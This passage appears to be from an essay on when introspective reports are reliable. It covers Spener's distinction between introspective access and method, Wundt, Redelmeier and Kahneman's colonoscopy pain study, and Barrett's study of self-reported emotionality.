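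In *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception*, Spener (2021) thinks that "Is introspection reliable?" combines two questions. One is about introspective *access*, the capacity that makes people aware of their own mental states. The other is about an introspective *method*, a way of using that capacity to investigate the mind. People can have a good capacity but use a bad method, as when someone with excellent eyesight tries to count a crowd at a glance. She argues that philosophers who use descriptions of what seeing is like to support a theory of perception ignore problems of method that the early psychologists had already identified. She recommends using introspection more carefully rather than giving it up.

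In other work Spener has argued that everyday abilities which depend on introspection give a way to calibrate it. For example, a man at the optician's says which of two lenses makes the letters look sharper. If he were usually wrong, his glasses wouldn't work. Most people's glasses do work, so people must be fairly good at comparing how sharp things look. No such practical test exists for whether joy is entirely bodily, or for how much of the visual field is clear at once.

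This helps explain why the same people can do so well in one experiment and so badly in another. Wundt was right that successful reports are mostly about something simple, such as which of two things is sharper, how vivid an image is, or which letter came next. But simplicity isn't enough, because people misjudged durations, which are as simple as anything one could report, as soon as a second task kept them busy.

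The successful reports are also immediate. In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman had 154 patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, which lasted from four minutes to over an hour. When the patients later rated the whole procedure, their ratings depended mainly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it had lasted. Each rating made during the procedure may have been accurate. If the patients made a mistake, it was in combining those moments from memory.

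Finally, it matters whether a report is about a particular experience or about one's experience in general. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found in 1998 that women described themselves as more emotional than men did. But when the same people rated their feelings after each conversation over a week, the averages for men and women were about the same. People can answer a general question from what they believe about themselves, or about women and men, without consulting any experience. The philosophers at the summer seminar had a similar difficulty. They could examine their thoughts at any moment of the week, but they were asked about thinking in general, and several of them had probably settled on an answer before they arrived.
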